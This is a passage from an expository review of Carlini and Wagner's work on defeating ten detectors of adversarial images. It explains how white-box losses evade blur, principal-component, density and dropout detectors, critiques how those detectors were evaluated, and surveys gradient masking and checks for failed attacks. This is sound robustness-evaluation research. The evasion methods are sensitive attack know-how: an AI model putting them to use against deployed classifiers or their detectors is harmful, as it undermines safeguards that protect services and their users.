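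For one loss based on probabilities, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ near the natural picture and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A weight c large enough to change the picture at the start of the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the boundary, where the loss outweighs the distance term and the search overshoots. They report that logit gradients usually vary by only about a factor of ten, so one value of c can work for the whole search.

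Likewise, an attacker targeting a detector needs a single loss that covers both the classifier and the detector and does not vary in size by orders of magnitude.

### Treating the detector as one more class

Grosse and colleagues retrain the classifier with an extra "adversarial" class, so an attacker needs no new loss to evade the detector. The attacker runs the L2 attack on the retrained network with an ordinary class as the target, and the target must score higher than every other class, including "adversarial". The attack succeeded on every digit, and the mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Grosse and colleagues had conceded in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks get past their approach, though they pointed out that such attacks take more computation.

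For the two detectors that are separate networks, Carlini and Wagner combined detector and classifier into a single function G. Let Z(x)ᵢ be the classifier's logits and d(x) the detector's own logit, which is above zero when the detector rejects the picture. G keeps the classifier's logits unchanged and adds an entry for an artificial "adversarial" class a:

G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for the ordinary classes

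G(x)ₐ = (d(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ

If d is above zero, the added entry is larger than every ordinary logit, so G gives the answer "adversarial". If d is below zero, the added entry is smaller than the top logit, and G gives the classifier's own answer. A small case with invented numbers confirms this:

| Picture | Cat | Dog | Truck | d | Added entry | Answer of G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 3.8 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 2.05 | Cat |
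| Fools the classifier only | 3.9 | 4.3 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 5.16 | Adversarial |
| Fools both | 3.9 | 4.3 | −2.0 | −0.1 | 3.87 | Dog |

The attacker runs the L2 attack on G with "dog" as the target. For the middle picture, "dog" has the highest logit of the ordinary classes but is below the added entry by 5.16 − 4.3 = 0.86. This gap equals the detector's logit d times the logit for "dog" (0.2 × 4.3), so the search can close it by lowering d. In the last row, "dog" has the highest entry overall and "cat" is again second, at 3.9, so the attack has succeeded.

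The construction works only if the top logit is positive. With logits of −1, −2 and −3 and d = 0.5, the added entry would be −1.5 and G would wrongly output an ordinary class. Adding a large enough constant to every logit fixes this without changing the softmax probabilities.

Carlini and Wagner chose the product because it is mostly linear, which keeps the added entry on the same scale as the logits. Using the detector's output probability instead would have brought back the flat slopes described above. Their slides on the work also give a simpler method, which adds a detector loss to the classifier's loss. Later researchers found better ways to pursue the two goals together.

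The attack on G succeeded against Gong's detector on every MNIST digit, with a mean distortion of 2.31. On CIFAR-10, Gong's and Grosse's detectors raised the distortion by less than 5 per cent, while Metzen's raised the mean distortion by 34 per cent, from 0.169 to 0.227.

Metzen and colleagues had themselves considered a white-box attacker, which they called a "dynamic adversary", and proposed hardening the detector by generating new examples from this attacker throughout training. Carlini and Wagner trained their copy of the detector on adversarial examples made in advance against the classifier alone, so the 34 per cent doesn't measure how difficult the hardened detector would have been to evade.

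### Filters as extra layers

A blur is even easier to attack, because a neural network can compute it. Averaging each 3 by 3 block is the same as adding a convolutional layer (one that slides a small filter across the picture) to the front of the network, with all nine weights fixed at 1/9. Carlini and Wagner ran the L2 attack on the combined classifier, F′(x) = F(blur(x)). The mean distortion did not increase, whereas an attacker who ignored the blur had to triple it to keep confident adversarial examples working.

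The blur removes only fine patterns. A checkerboard of +4 and −4 level changes shifts the average of each 3×3 block by only about 0.4 of a level, because the changes nearly cancel. Raising all nine pixels by 4 levels raises the average by 4. Gradients computed through the blur point the attacker towards changes that survive it.

Restricting a classifier to the first few principal components is also a fixed linear operation, so the attacker can compute gradients through it in the same way. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 versions of Bhagoji's classifier on MNIST, keeping between 9 and all 784 components. The version with 25 components was the hardest to fool, needing nearly three times as much distortion as the one with all 784. But all 26 were fully connected networks, which are easier to fool than convolutional ones. Almost any undefended convolutional network needed more distortion than the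 25-component version and was also more accurate (99.5 per cent, against 97 per cent or a little higher).

The comparison so far mixes the effect of limiting the components with the effect of the network type. Carlini and Wagner separated the two by reducing each picture to its first components, turning the result back into a picture and giving it to a convolutional network. This network was no harder to fool than one that received the original pictures. Limiting the components therefore made only the weaker type of network harder to fool.

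This result also shows that Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector fails. Adversarial examples for the reduced classifier differ from their originals only in the first components, so the later ones, which the detector uses, are unchanged. On MNIST those later components consist mostly of pixels along the border, which are almost always black, and an attacker can leave them alone. The attack moves the perturbation into directions where natural pictures vary a lot, which is the strategy suggested by the idealised calculations in the previous section.

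The attacker needed no special loss to defeat Li and Li's chain of classifiers or the set comparison by Grosse and colleagues, because both had already failed against an attacker who didn't know about them.

### A penalty for low density

Feinman and colleagues look at a picture after the classifier has processed it. Let φ(x) be the list of values in the classifier's last hidden layer, just before the logits. If the classifier labels x as class t, the detector compares φ(x) with the values for the training pictures s of that class, and computes an estimate of density:

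K(x) = average over s of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² )

The bandwidth σ sets how fast a training picture's contribution to the density fades with distance. With σ = 2, three training pictures at distances of 1, 2 and 3 give a density of 0.42, while three at distances of 4, 5 and 6 give 0.007. The detector rejects pictures with low density, assuming that they do not resemble the class the classifier has put them in.

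Carlini and Wagner's paper misprints the formula, leaving out the minus sign that the original by Feinman and colleagues has in the exponent. Without it, a training picture at a distance of 2σ would contribute 55 and an identical one only 1, so the least typical pictures would get the highest density.

To evade the detector, Carlini and Wagner added a penalty to the loss:

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + max(−log K(x′) − ε, 0) )

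The penalty is zero once the density is high enough. Carlini and Wagner set ε to the median of −log K for training pictures, so an adversarial example with no penalty looks at least as typical as half of the training data. If ε is 0.9 in the example above, the picture with a density of 0.42 has no penalty and the one with 0.007 has a penalty of about 4.1. The logarithm serves the same purpose as using logits in the classifier's loss. Far from the training pictures, the density is almost zero and almost flat, but its negative logarithm grows roughly with the squared distance, which gives the search a usable slope.

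Carlini and Wagner found it useful to search in two stages. The attacker first ignores the detector and makes a high-confidence adversarial example, in which the target class scores well above the others. The attacker then searches again from this picture, with the penalty included and a new binary search for c. The margin from the first stage lets the picture change somewhat and still keep the wrong label.

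An experiment by Feinman and colleagues suggests why the density can be manipulated this way. They ran a gradient attack on a few MNIST digits and plotted the density for the original class and the wrong class at each step. The density fell for the original class and rose for the wrong one, and the curves usually crossed near the point where the label changed. An attack that continues past that point is therefore already moving toward inputs the detector is less likely to flag. On MNIST, evading the detector still required more distortion, with the mean rising from 2.05 to 3.81. On CIFAR-10, the density gave no protection even against an attacker unaware of the detector.

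### Fooling a network that changes at random

The other detector by Feinman and colleagues uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Normally dropout stops when training ends. The detector keeps it on, runs the picture through the network 50 times with different units missing, and measures how much the outputs vary:

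U(x) = (average of ŷ · ŷ) − ȳ · ȳ

Here ŷ is the list of class probabilities from one run and ȳ is the average of these lists over all runs. Suppose there are two classes and three runs. If the probabilities for "dog" are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the uncertainty U is 0.21. If the probabilities are 0.90, 0.95 and 0.92, U is 0.0008. The detector rejects pictures with high uncertainty.

Feinman and colleagues had already found a case where dropout uncertainty was a poor signal. When they ran one gradient attack well beyond the point where the label changed, only 4 per cent of the resulting CIFAR-10 examples had higher uncertainty than the originals. Density was more useful here, since it was lower than the original's for 98.8 per cent of the examples, so they proposed combining the two scores. Carlini and Wagner counted density and dropout as two detectors and attacked each separately, so their results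 do not show how much distortion an attacker would need to evade both at once.

Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack on dropout went badly, and the detector still caught 60 per cent of the adversarial examples. They then sampled K randomly thinned networks, fixed the randomness in each, and added up their losses:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′)

Each term is the usual logit loss for one of the sampled networks. If all the networks in a large enough sample give a picture the target label, a newly drawn network very probably will too, and the outputs will vary little.

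The floor of −κ on each term limits how much a lead in one network can offset gaps in the others. Suppose the target trails by 0.3 in one network and by 0.8 in another, and leads by 1.2 in a third. Without the floor, the sum is −0.1, which looks like success even though two of the three networks still give a different label. With κ = 0, the third network contributes nothing and the loss is 1.1, so the search keeps working on the two networks it has not yet fooled.

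This attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. The mean distortion on MNIST was 3.68, compared with 2.05 without the detector. On CIFAR-10 it was about 1.1, which Carlini and Wagner describe as five times larger than the baseline.

### How much each detector cost the attacker

| Detector | Pictures | Mean L2 distance without it | Mean L2 distance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
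| Separate network (Gong) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Blur (Li and Li) | MNIST | 2.05 | no increase | 0% |
| Dropout (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Density (Feinman) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout (Feinman) | CIFAR-10 | about 0.22 | about 1.1 | about fivefold |

The baseline of 0.22 in the last row is 1.1 divided by five. But the value measured for the classifier with Metzen's detector was 0.169, which would make 1.1 an increase of six and a half times.

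Carlini and Wagner say that dropout's 3.68 was the largest distortion any of the detectors required, but they report 3.81 for density. Elsewhere in the paper they call density the most effective defence on MNIST, which agrees with these figures. Dropout was clearly the strongest on CIFAR-10, but its margin is less certain. The summary table in the paper's first draft listed a 95 per cent increase in distortion for dropout on that dataset, while the published version lists a fivefold increase.

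Dropout held up best because even an attacker who knows every parameter can't know which units the next run will switch off. The adversarial example has to work on networks the attacker has not seen, which makes a white-box attack almost as hard as making examples that transfer to another model. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples need about four times the distortion of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner therefore consider dropout a partial success, and the only one of the ten defences they would not call completely broken.

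A simplified calculation shows why randomness forces an attacker to change the picture more. Suppose that the gradient of each thinned network has one part shared by all the networks and another, at right angles to it, that is specific to that network. An attacker can use the whole gradient of a fixed network, but can rely only on the shared part when the network is random, because the specific part differs in every run. If the shared part is a fifth as long as the whole gradient, the attacker must move the picture five times as far to close the same gap, as on CIFAR-10. The 80 per cent increase on MNIST would imply a shared part a little over half as long as the whole. Randomness would therefore protect better if the networks had less in common. Carlini and Wagner considered randomness the most promising direction for future work, especially if someone found a way to prevent transfer.

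Carlini and Wagner describe the CIFAR-10 examples as entirely imperceptible even at a distortion of 1.1. Spread evenly, that distortion changes each pixel value by about 5 levels. People in Redgrave and Czajka's experiment spotted most bird photographs altered by at most 4 levels per value. The figures aren't directly comparable, because CIFAR-10 pictures are much smaller than those photographs, but Carlini and Wagner judged the pictures by looking at them and didn't run a test with viewers.

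### What one successful attack proves

Examples that get past a detector refute a designer's claim that no attacker can do so, however many others the detector rejects. Success rates of 98 to 100 per cent also refute weaker claims, such as that the detector stops most attacks at the same distortion. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them, and their attacks might have succeeded because the copies were poor. They reduced this risk by checking, for example, that their versions of Grosse's and Metzen's detectors caught simple attacks nearly every time, as the designers had reported.

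A failed attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt on the dropout detector, they would have reported that it catches 60 per cent of white-box attacks. They warn that attacking with the most obvious loss function often makes a defence look far stronger than it is.

Carlini and Wagner had seen this before with defensive distillation, a training method meant to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 to 0.5 per cent. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains, distillation made the logits roughly a hundred times larger, which pushed the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients often rounded to zero. The L2 attack, which uses the logits instead, found an adversarial example every time.

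For the same reason, the distortions in the table are upper bounds on what an attacker needs. For density, undetected adversarial examples exist at an average distance of about 3.81, and a better search might find closer ones. Carlini and Wagner also set a harder goal than most real attackers would need to meet. In the first draft, their attack had to leave the detector no better than random guessing even when the defender accepted a false positive rate of 50 per cent. A practical defender could probably tolerate only a rate below 1 per cent, and an attacker might be content to succeed much less than half the time.

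The experiments rule out ten particular detectors and show that adversarial examples can avoid the telltale properties those detectors rely on. Carlini and Wagner conclude only that nobody has so far identified an intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from natural pictures. Successful attacks on existing detectors, however many, can't prove that every detector must fail, because a new one could measure something that an attacker can't disguise without making the change obvious.

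## Carlini and Wagner's critique of how detectors had been tested

The designers of the ten defences had run their own tests, and most had reported good results. Carlini and Wagner argue that those tests were flawed. Their results are evidence against five assumptions, although no designer made all five.

Much of the evidence comes from running the L2 attack against the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. Six of the ten defences did much worse in this test than their designers had expected.

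| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class (Grosse) | caught 98.5% | caught 70% at 40% false positives |
| Separate network (Gong) | caught 98% | caught 70% at 40% false positives |
| Inner-layer network (Metzen) | – | caught 81% at 28% false positives |
| Last principal components (Hendrycks and Gimpel) | worked | no detectable difference |
| Inner-layer components, first stage (Li and Li) | caught 62% at 37% false positives | caught 56% at 40% false positives |
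| Set comparison (Grosse) | missed sets of 100 | missed a set of 10,000 |
| Density (Feinman) | worked | failed |
| Dropout (Feinman) | caught 75% | caught 95% |
| Blur (Li and Li) | corrected 80% of low-confidence examples | – |

The table leaves out Bhagoji's classifier, for which Carlini and Wagner report only a white-box attack.

### Assumption 1: adversarial examples differ intrinsically from natural pictures

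If every adversarial example had a property that natural pictures lack, a defender could look for it and no attacker could hide it. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) seemed to have found such a property with the principal-component detector in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. The detector splits each picture into its principal components, divides each component by its standard deviation across the training pictures (whitening), and computes the variance of the last few whitened values. On MNIST, this variance perfectly separated natural digits from adversarial ones. For every digit altered by a one-step attack, it was more than ten billion standard deviations from the average for natural digits.

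Carlini and Wagner reproduced the signal on MNIST and looked for its cause. The makers of MNIST centred each digit in a larger frame, so the pixels along the border are almost always zero. The last principal components consist mainly of these pixels, and the last 74 of the 784 account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Whitening magnifies these components. If natural pictures vary along one of them by a trillionth of a grey level, a change of one level becomes a whitened value of a trillion. An ordinary attack brightens the border slightly, and the detector picks this up.

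The difference comes from the way people prepared the digits. On CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUC of 0.93 against an iterative attack, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between the components of natural and adversarial pictures. The size of the perturbations may explain the disagreement. Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative attack had an L2 distance of 0.43 in another CIFAR-10 experiment with the same step size, while Carlini and Wagner needed 0.169 against a different classifier.

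The density score proposed by Feinman and colleagues can rise or fall depending on the attack. In their own CIFAR-10 test, the attack changed images far more than was needed to change their labels, and density almost always fell. Carlini and Wagner looked for the closest adversarial example, and 80 per cent of theirs had a *higher* density than the original images, so a detector that treated low density as suspicious would usually have rated the original as more suspicious than the adversarial version.

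### The maximum mean discrepancy test

Grosse and colleagues gave the defender an easier problem: decide whether a set of pictures is all natural or all adversarial, given another set known to be natural. If both sets come from the same distribution, any function of a picture should have about the same average over each. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the largest difference between the two averages for any function in a chosen family.

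In practice the family comes from a kernel k(x, y), which measures similarity. A Gaussian kernel is 1 for identical pictures and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy then has a simple estimate:

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 · average of k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different pictures from the first set, and y and y′ are different pictures from the second. The estimate is large when pictures resemble their own set more than the other.

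To judge whether a value is large enough to matter, the defender pools the two sets, shuffles them into two new ones and computes the estimate again, many times over. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the original. For example, suppose the sets contain single numbers instead of pictures, {0, 1} and {3, 4}, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²). The estimate is 0.73. The other two possible splits, {0, 3} with {1, 4} and {0, 4} with {1, 3}, give −0.38 and −0.35. The original split gives the largest value, but with only three possible splits this could happen by chance a third of the time, so a convincing test needs larger sets.

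Grosse and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that two sets of inputs came from the same distribution when p fell below 0.05. With sets of 50 digits, their test detected a one-step attack in all 200 repetitions, and with sets of 100 it detected an attack that changes only a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their L2 attack. The test failed to detect sets of 100 adversarial digits, and on CIFAR-10 it failed to detect a set of 10,000, which used every image in the test set.

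The size of the change explains at least part of this. The one-step attack moved each pixel by up to 0.275 of its range, an L2 distance of up to 0.275 × √784 = 7.7, nearly four times the 2.05 that Carlini and Wagner needed. Grosse and colleagues had already found that their test could miss a small change. An attack on a decision tree, which changed one pixel on average, left the discrepancy at 0.100, compared with 0.105 for unaltered digits, and the test missed it even with sets of 500. They also found that harmless blurring raised the discrepancy to 1.02, more than any attack did, so a large discrepancy is not specific evidence of an attack.

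The best reply came from Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*. They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and it failed again, which they attributed largely to the kernel. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives no extra weight to where two distributions differ, and earlier researchers had not tuned its width. Gao and colleagues instead compared values from a late layer of a classifier and tuned the kernel on part of the data being tested. With sets of 500 images and L-infinity perturbations of up to 8/255, their version detected six attacks, including one by Carlini and Wagner, more reliably than the other tests they tried.

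They also corrected the shuffling, which assumes that the pictures are independent. An attacker who makes four adversarial pictures from one photograph breaks this assumption, and the ordinary test gives too many false alarms.

Gao and colleagues also tried to defeat their own test. When they attacked the classifier and the test together, only 61 per cent of the pictures fooled the classifier, and the test still detected the set. But they attacked a simplified version of the test with fixed parameters, arguing that an attacker cannot target a kernel that the defender retunes for each new set. Even their smallest attacks could change each value by up to 6 levels, whereas Carlini and Wagner needed the equivalent of less than one.

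Gao and colleagues' result shows that sets of adversarial examples made by known attacks can differ statistically from natural ones, but it doesn't give defenders a property they could check in a single picture. Carlini and Wagner had limited their conclusion to statistical tests "without significant modification", and Gao and colleagues modified the test a great deal.

### Assumption 2: detecting weak attacks is enough

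Designers often tested their detectors with the one-step attack or with the saliency-map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels at a time. Goodfellow and colleagues had devised the one-step attack to show that networks behave almost linearly, not to measure how well a defence works. Carlini and Wagner's copy of Metzen's detector caught 99 per cent of these simple attacks. Against the L2 attack, it caught 81 per cent of adversarial examples and rejected 28 per cent of natural pictures.

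Other detectors' performance fell similarly. On MNIST, dropout caught 96 per cent of simple attacks, with under 1 per cent false positives, but only 75 per cent of L2 attacks. The first stage of Li and Li's chain of classifiers had caught 80 per cent of examples from an older attack by Szegedy and colleagues without a single false positive. Against the L2 attack on MNIST, the first stage had a false positive rate of 37 per cent, which is far too high for a chain, because a picture has to pass every stage. Five stages that each independently rejected 37 per cent of natural pictures would together reject 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90 per cent. The actual chain rejected 92 per cent of natural pictures on MNIST and 98 per cent on CIFAR-10.

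An attacker can also defeat some detectors without knowing about them, by making the classifier more confident in the wrong class. The blur corrected 80 per cent of low-confidence examples but failed on high-confidence ones with three times the distortion. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* reports the same weakness in a later detector, based on the distances between an input and its neighbours (local intrinsic dimensionality). High-confidence examples evaded that detector even though the attacker had not taken it into account.

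Training on stronger attacks worked for Grosse's and Gong's detectors on MNIST. After training on L2 attacks, they caught about 98 per cent of new ones, and training on untargeted examples was enough to catch targeted ones. Carlini and Wagner give no false positive rate with these figures, though they ask other researchers to report it. Li and Li's detector still performed poorly after such training. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), a survey, points out that Grosse's method needs examples of an attack before anyone can train the detector, so new attacks remain a danger.

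Metzen and colleagues could give a different answer, that they might have trained their detector better. Carlini and Wagner found it very hard to train, and 81 per cent was the best result they could get. The fall from 99 per cent is still informative, because it occurred in the same copy of the detector when only the attack changed.

Grosse and colleagues had noted that optimisation-based attacks take more computation. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects this as a defence, because a classifier is no more robust if an adversarial example takes ten seconds to find instead of one.

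### Assumption 3: results on MNIST carry over to other pictures

MNIST is an attractive first test because it is small and quick to work with, but the border-pixel signal and the density score both worked on MNIST and failed on CIFAR-10. Grosse's and Gong's detectors caught about 98 per cent of L2 attacks on MNIST; on CIFAR-10 they caught 70 per cent, with a false positive rate of 40 per cent. Neither group had claimed that its method would work on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner report that some defences tested only on MNIST could not detect even the one-step attack on CIFAR-10.

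Detectors don't always do better on MNIST. Dropout caught 95 per cent of L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 but only 75 per cent on MNIST, so researchers can't correct for the choice of data by slightly lowering every MNIST result. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the density score works much like a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture by the training pictures most like it. Earlier work had found a similar method effective on MNIST.

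Some designers had looked beyond MNIST. Hendrycks and Gimpel used three image datasets, and Grosse and colleagues added Android apps and medical data. But testing on more data helps only if the attack suits that data. The app data records each feature as 1 if present and 0 if absent, while the one-step attack produces fractions, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge makes it easy to spot.

A version of Carlini and Wagner's objection applies to their own tests. Li and Li had tested their detector on ImageNet, but Carlini and Wagner tested it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They justified this by citing evidence that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. That evidence concerns classifiers, so it doesn't show how well Li and Li's detector would do on ImageNet against the L2 attack.

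### Assumption 4: the attacker will not respond to the detector

The white-box attacks in the previous section are the evidence against this assumption. Some designers had considered that it might be wrong. Metzen and colleagues proposed training against an attacker who keeps targeting the detector. Grosse and colleagues tested against attackers who build a substitute model, and still detected at least 60 per cent of the attackers' examples.

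Hendrycks and Gimpel went further and tried to make adversarial pictures whose last components had a normal variance v. They wrote μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of this variance among natural pictures, and added two penalties to the attacker's loss:

−log(μ + σ − v) − log(v − μ + σ)

Each penalty grows without limit as v approaches one end of the range from μ − σ to μ + σ, so the search should stay inside that range. The search produced no adversarial digits on MNIST and failed for 92 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures. They concluded that normal variances were difficult for an attacker to achieve.

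The search may also have failed on MNIST because of how the penalty was built. Natural digits hardly vary in the border pixels, so the permitted range there is extremely narrow. Almost any step that changes the border leaves that range, and a logarithm in the penalty becomes undefined. Carlini and Wagner needed no penalty because their attack left the last components unchanged.

Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that future attacks "may completely bypass each of these" detectors, but argued that evading them would at least force larger changes to the input. They had seen this with another detector, which checks whether the classifier's probabilities look typical. Bringing the probabilities within one standard deviation of normal raised the L2 distance from 0.43 to 1.38, and the attack succeeded 83 per cent of the time.

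They therefore recommended combining detectors, and the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that some later methods combine strategies. However, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* cites evidence that a group of defences is usually not much stronger than its strongest member.

### Assumption 5: accuracy is an adequate measure

Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with an accuracy of 60 per cent can be very useful or worthless. Suppose that half of the test pictures are adversarial. A detector that catches 20 per cent of them without rejecting any natural picture has an accuracy of 60 per cent. A detector that catches 95 per cent of them but rejects 75 per cent of natural pictures has the same accuracy, and would be unusable in a service.

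Tests with equal numbers of natural and adversarial pictures, like the balanced set on which Metzen and colleagues trained their detector, also hide what happens when attacks are rare. Let p be the share of inputs that are adversarial, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. The share of alarms that are real is

p·t / ( p·t + (1 − p)·f )

Metzen's detector has t = 0.81 and f = 0.28, so 74 per cent of its alarms are real if half of the inputs are adversarial. If one input in 10,000 is adversarial, 10,000 inputs produce on average 0.81 real alarms and 2,800 false ones, so about one alarm in 3,500 is real. Cutting the false positive rate to 1 per cent while still catching 81 per cent of attacks would raise this to about one in 120. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.008 per cent.

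Accuracy would not show any of this, because a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99 per cent of these inputs correctly, while Metzen's detector would classify only about 72 per cent correctly.

Hendrycks and Gimpel had avoided reporting accuracy because it depends on the threshold. They reported the AUC instead, and added a measure based on precision (the share of alarms that are real) because the AUC can mislead when attacks are rare. But random guessing would score 50 per cent on this second measure, which means they computed it on equal numbers of natural and adversarial pictures. Their scores therefore don't show how well the detector would work if attacks were rare.

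The strongest defence of the usual practice is that nobody knows p, the real share of attacks, which also varies from service to service. An attacker can send thousands of adversarial inputs in an hour, which sharply raises p. False alarms may also do little harm if they only lead to a second check. These are reasons to report true and false positive rates separately, since neither depends on p and each user can apply their own value of p.

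### The five recommendations

Carlini and Wagner ended with five rules for anyone who proposes a defence:

1. Test against the strongest known attacks. The one-step and saliency-map attacks are acceptable as a first check only.
2. Show that white-box attacks fail, using a strong iterative attack whose loss covers both the classifier and the detector.
3. Report true and false positive rates, including at least the true positive rate at 1 per cent false positives, and preferably the whole ROC curve.
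4. Test on more than MNIST. CIFAR-10 was a reasonable choice in 2017, but they expected that better defences would need harder data such as ImageNet.
5. Release the source code.

They concede that much of this may look obvious, but say that most of the papers they examined followed none of it. The last rule addresses the time it takes to rebuild a defence before testing it. Carlini and colleagues report that rebuilding the defences for *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* took five times as long as testing them. They ask designers to release the trained model too.

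### Gradient masking

A test that follows the second rule can still be unsound, because a white-box attack can fail even when the defence is not robust. One cause is gradient masking, in which a defence gives the attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Anish Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, eight classifiers and one detector. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers got past six of these completely and one partially.

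They distinguish three causes. Some defences include a step, such as rounding, that has no usable gradient. Others make random choices, so a gradient computed for one choice is misleading for the next. Others run so many computations in a row that the gradient becomes extremely small or extremely large.

Thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, illustrates the first cause. For example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker can use the real encoding to compute the classifier's answer and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. The designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30 per cent, while adversarial training alone kept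 about 50 per cent.

Against randomised defences, the attacker averages the gradient over many random choices, much as Carlini and Wagner had done in their attack on dropout. Against defences that rely on very long computations, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the troublesome step.

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of masking, each a result that a properly working attack should not produce:

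| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| One large step works better than many small ones | An iterative attack is the stronger method and should do at least as well |
| An attack without gradients beats the white-box attack | The white-box attacker has the same information and more |
| The attack fails even with no limit on distortion | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
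| Random changes succeed where the gradient search fails | A useful gradient should do better than chance |
| A larger budget does not raise the success rate | It contains every picture that the smaller one allows |

The designers of thermometer encoding had seen one of these signs in their own results. Adversarial examples made on a different model cut their model's accuracy to 67 per cent, while their white-box attack cut it only to 80 per cent.

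With a small adjustment, the signs also apply to detectors. An attacker with an unlimited budget could submit a natural picture of the target class that the detector accepts, so an unlimited attack should still always succeed. If the success rate falls as the budget grows, a likely reason is that the attack makes larger changes to fool the classifier more thoroughly, and these changes are easier to detect.

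Carlini and colleagues turned such signs into a longer checklist in 2019. They asked researchers to check, for each picture, whether any of their attacks succeeds. If two attacks each succeed on a different half of the pictures, the defence protects none of them, although it would seem to protect 50 per cent if tested against either attack alone. They also asked researchers to try a gradient-free attack and to show that doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

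### Checking whether the attack worked

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, note that other researchers found mistakes of the same kind in 13 defences published after the 2019 guidelines. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues found the same fault in tests of defences for language models, which designers had mostly tested against attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

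Pintor and colleagues automated part of the checking with six indicators computed from the attack itself:

- The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error.
- The loss changes by 10 per cent or more, on average, among points extremely close to the picture.
- The search passed through an adversarial example but returned a later picture that was not one.
- The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps.
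- The example fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the defence itself.
- The attack fails even with no limit on distortion.

The third indicator revealed a programming error in the four most widely used attack libraries, whose versions of projected gradient descent returned the last picture instead of the best one. The fifth matters most for detectors, because an attacker unaware of the detector is in effect attacking the system without it.

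One of their cases was a detector that, like Grosse's, treats "adversarial" as an extra class. The system kept 75 per cent accuracy under the original attack. The indicators showed that the search had not finished on any of the 100 pictures, and that it also failed without a distortion limit, sometimes because it got stuck in the "adversarial" class. Accuracy fell to 3 per cent when the attack used more steps and a changed loss.

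Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can reveal known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. Even if no indicator gives a warning, a better attack may exist.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a modified classifier that is known to have adversarial examples. They keep all of the original classifier except its last layer. For each test picture, they train a new last layer to separate slightly altered copies from copies altered as much as the attack is allowed. The strongly altered copies are then adversarial examples by construction, so an attack that finds none is too weak to support any claim about the original defence.

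Detectors need two versions of this test. In the regular version, the hidden examples are ones the detector accepts. But the detector may reject hardly anything in this artificial task, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. In the inverted version, the attack has to find an example that the detector *rejects*. Only an attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

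Zimmermann and colleagues applied their method to one detector that nobody had independently tested. The designers' attack, which ignored the detector, found the hidden examples 26 per cent of the time in the regular version and 63 per cent in the inverted one. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector found them 99 per cent of the time, and it cut the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 99 per cent to below 12 per cent.

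The original attacks failed the test for 11 of 13 published defences. All 13 defences turned out to be breakable, so the experiment shows that the test detects most flawed evaluations, but it can't show how often the test would reject a sound one. The test passed two flawed evaluations, one of which used a sound attack with the wrong labels. Four improved attacks also failed the test, even though they had already broken the defences.

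Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defence to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. An error in the proof leaves people without a reason to believe the theorem, but doesn't show that it is false. Similarly, showing that a detector's 99 per cent detection rate was measured against a weak attack removes the evidence for the detector, but actual adversarial examples are needed to show that it fails. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined thirteen defences, likewise disclaims any conclusion that the techniques behind them have no merit.

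Bad tests have led researchers to reject good ideas before. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a critical re-test of a failed defence, points out that adversarial training succeeded because researchers carefully returned to an idea that others had tried and wrongly dismissed.

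## Later attacks on detectors that had passed their authors' tests

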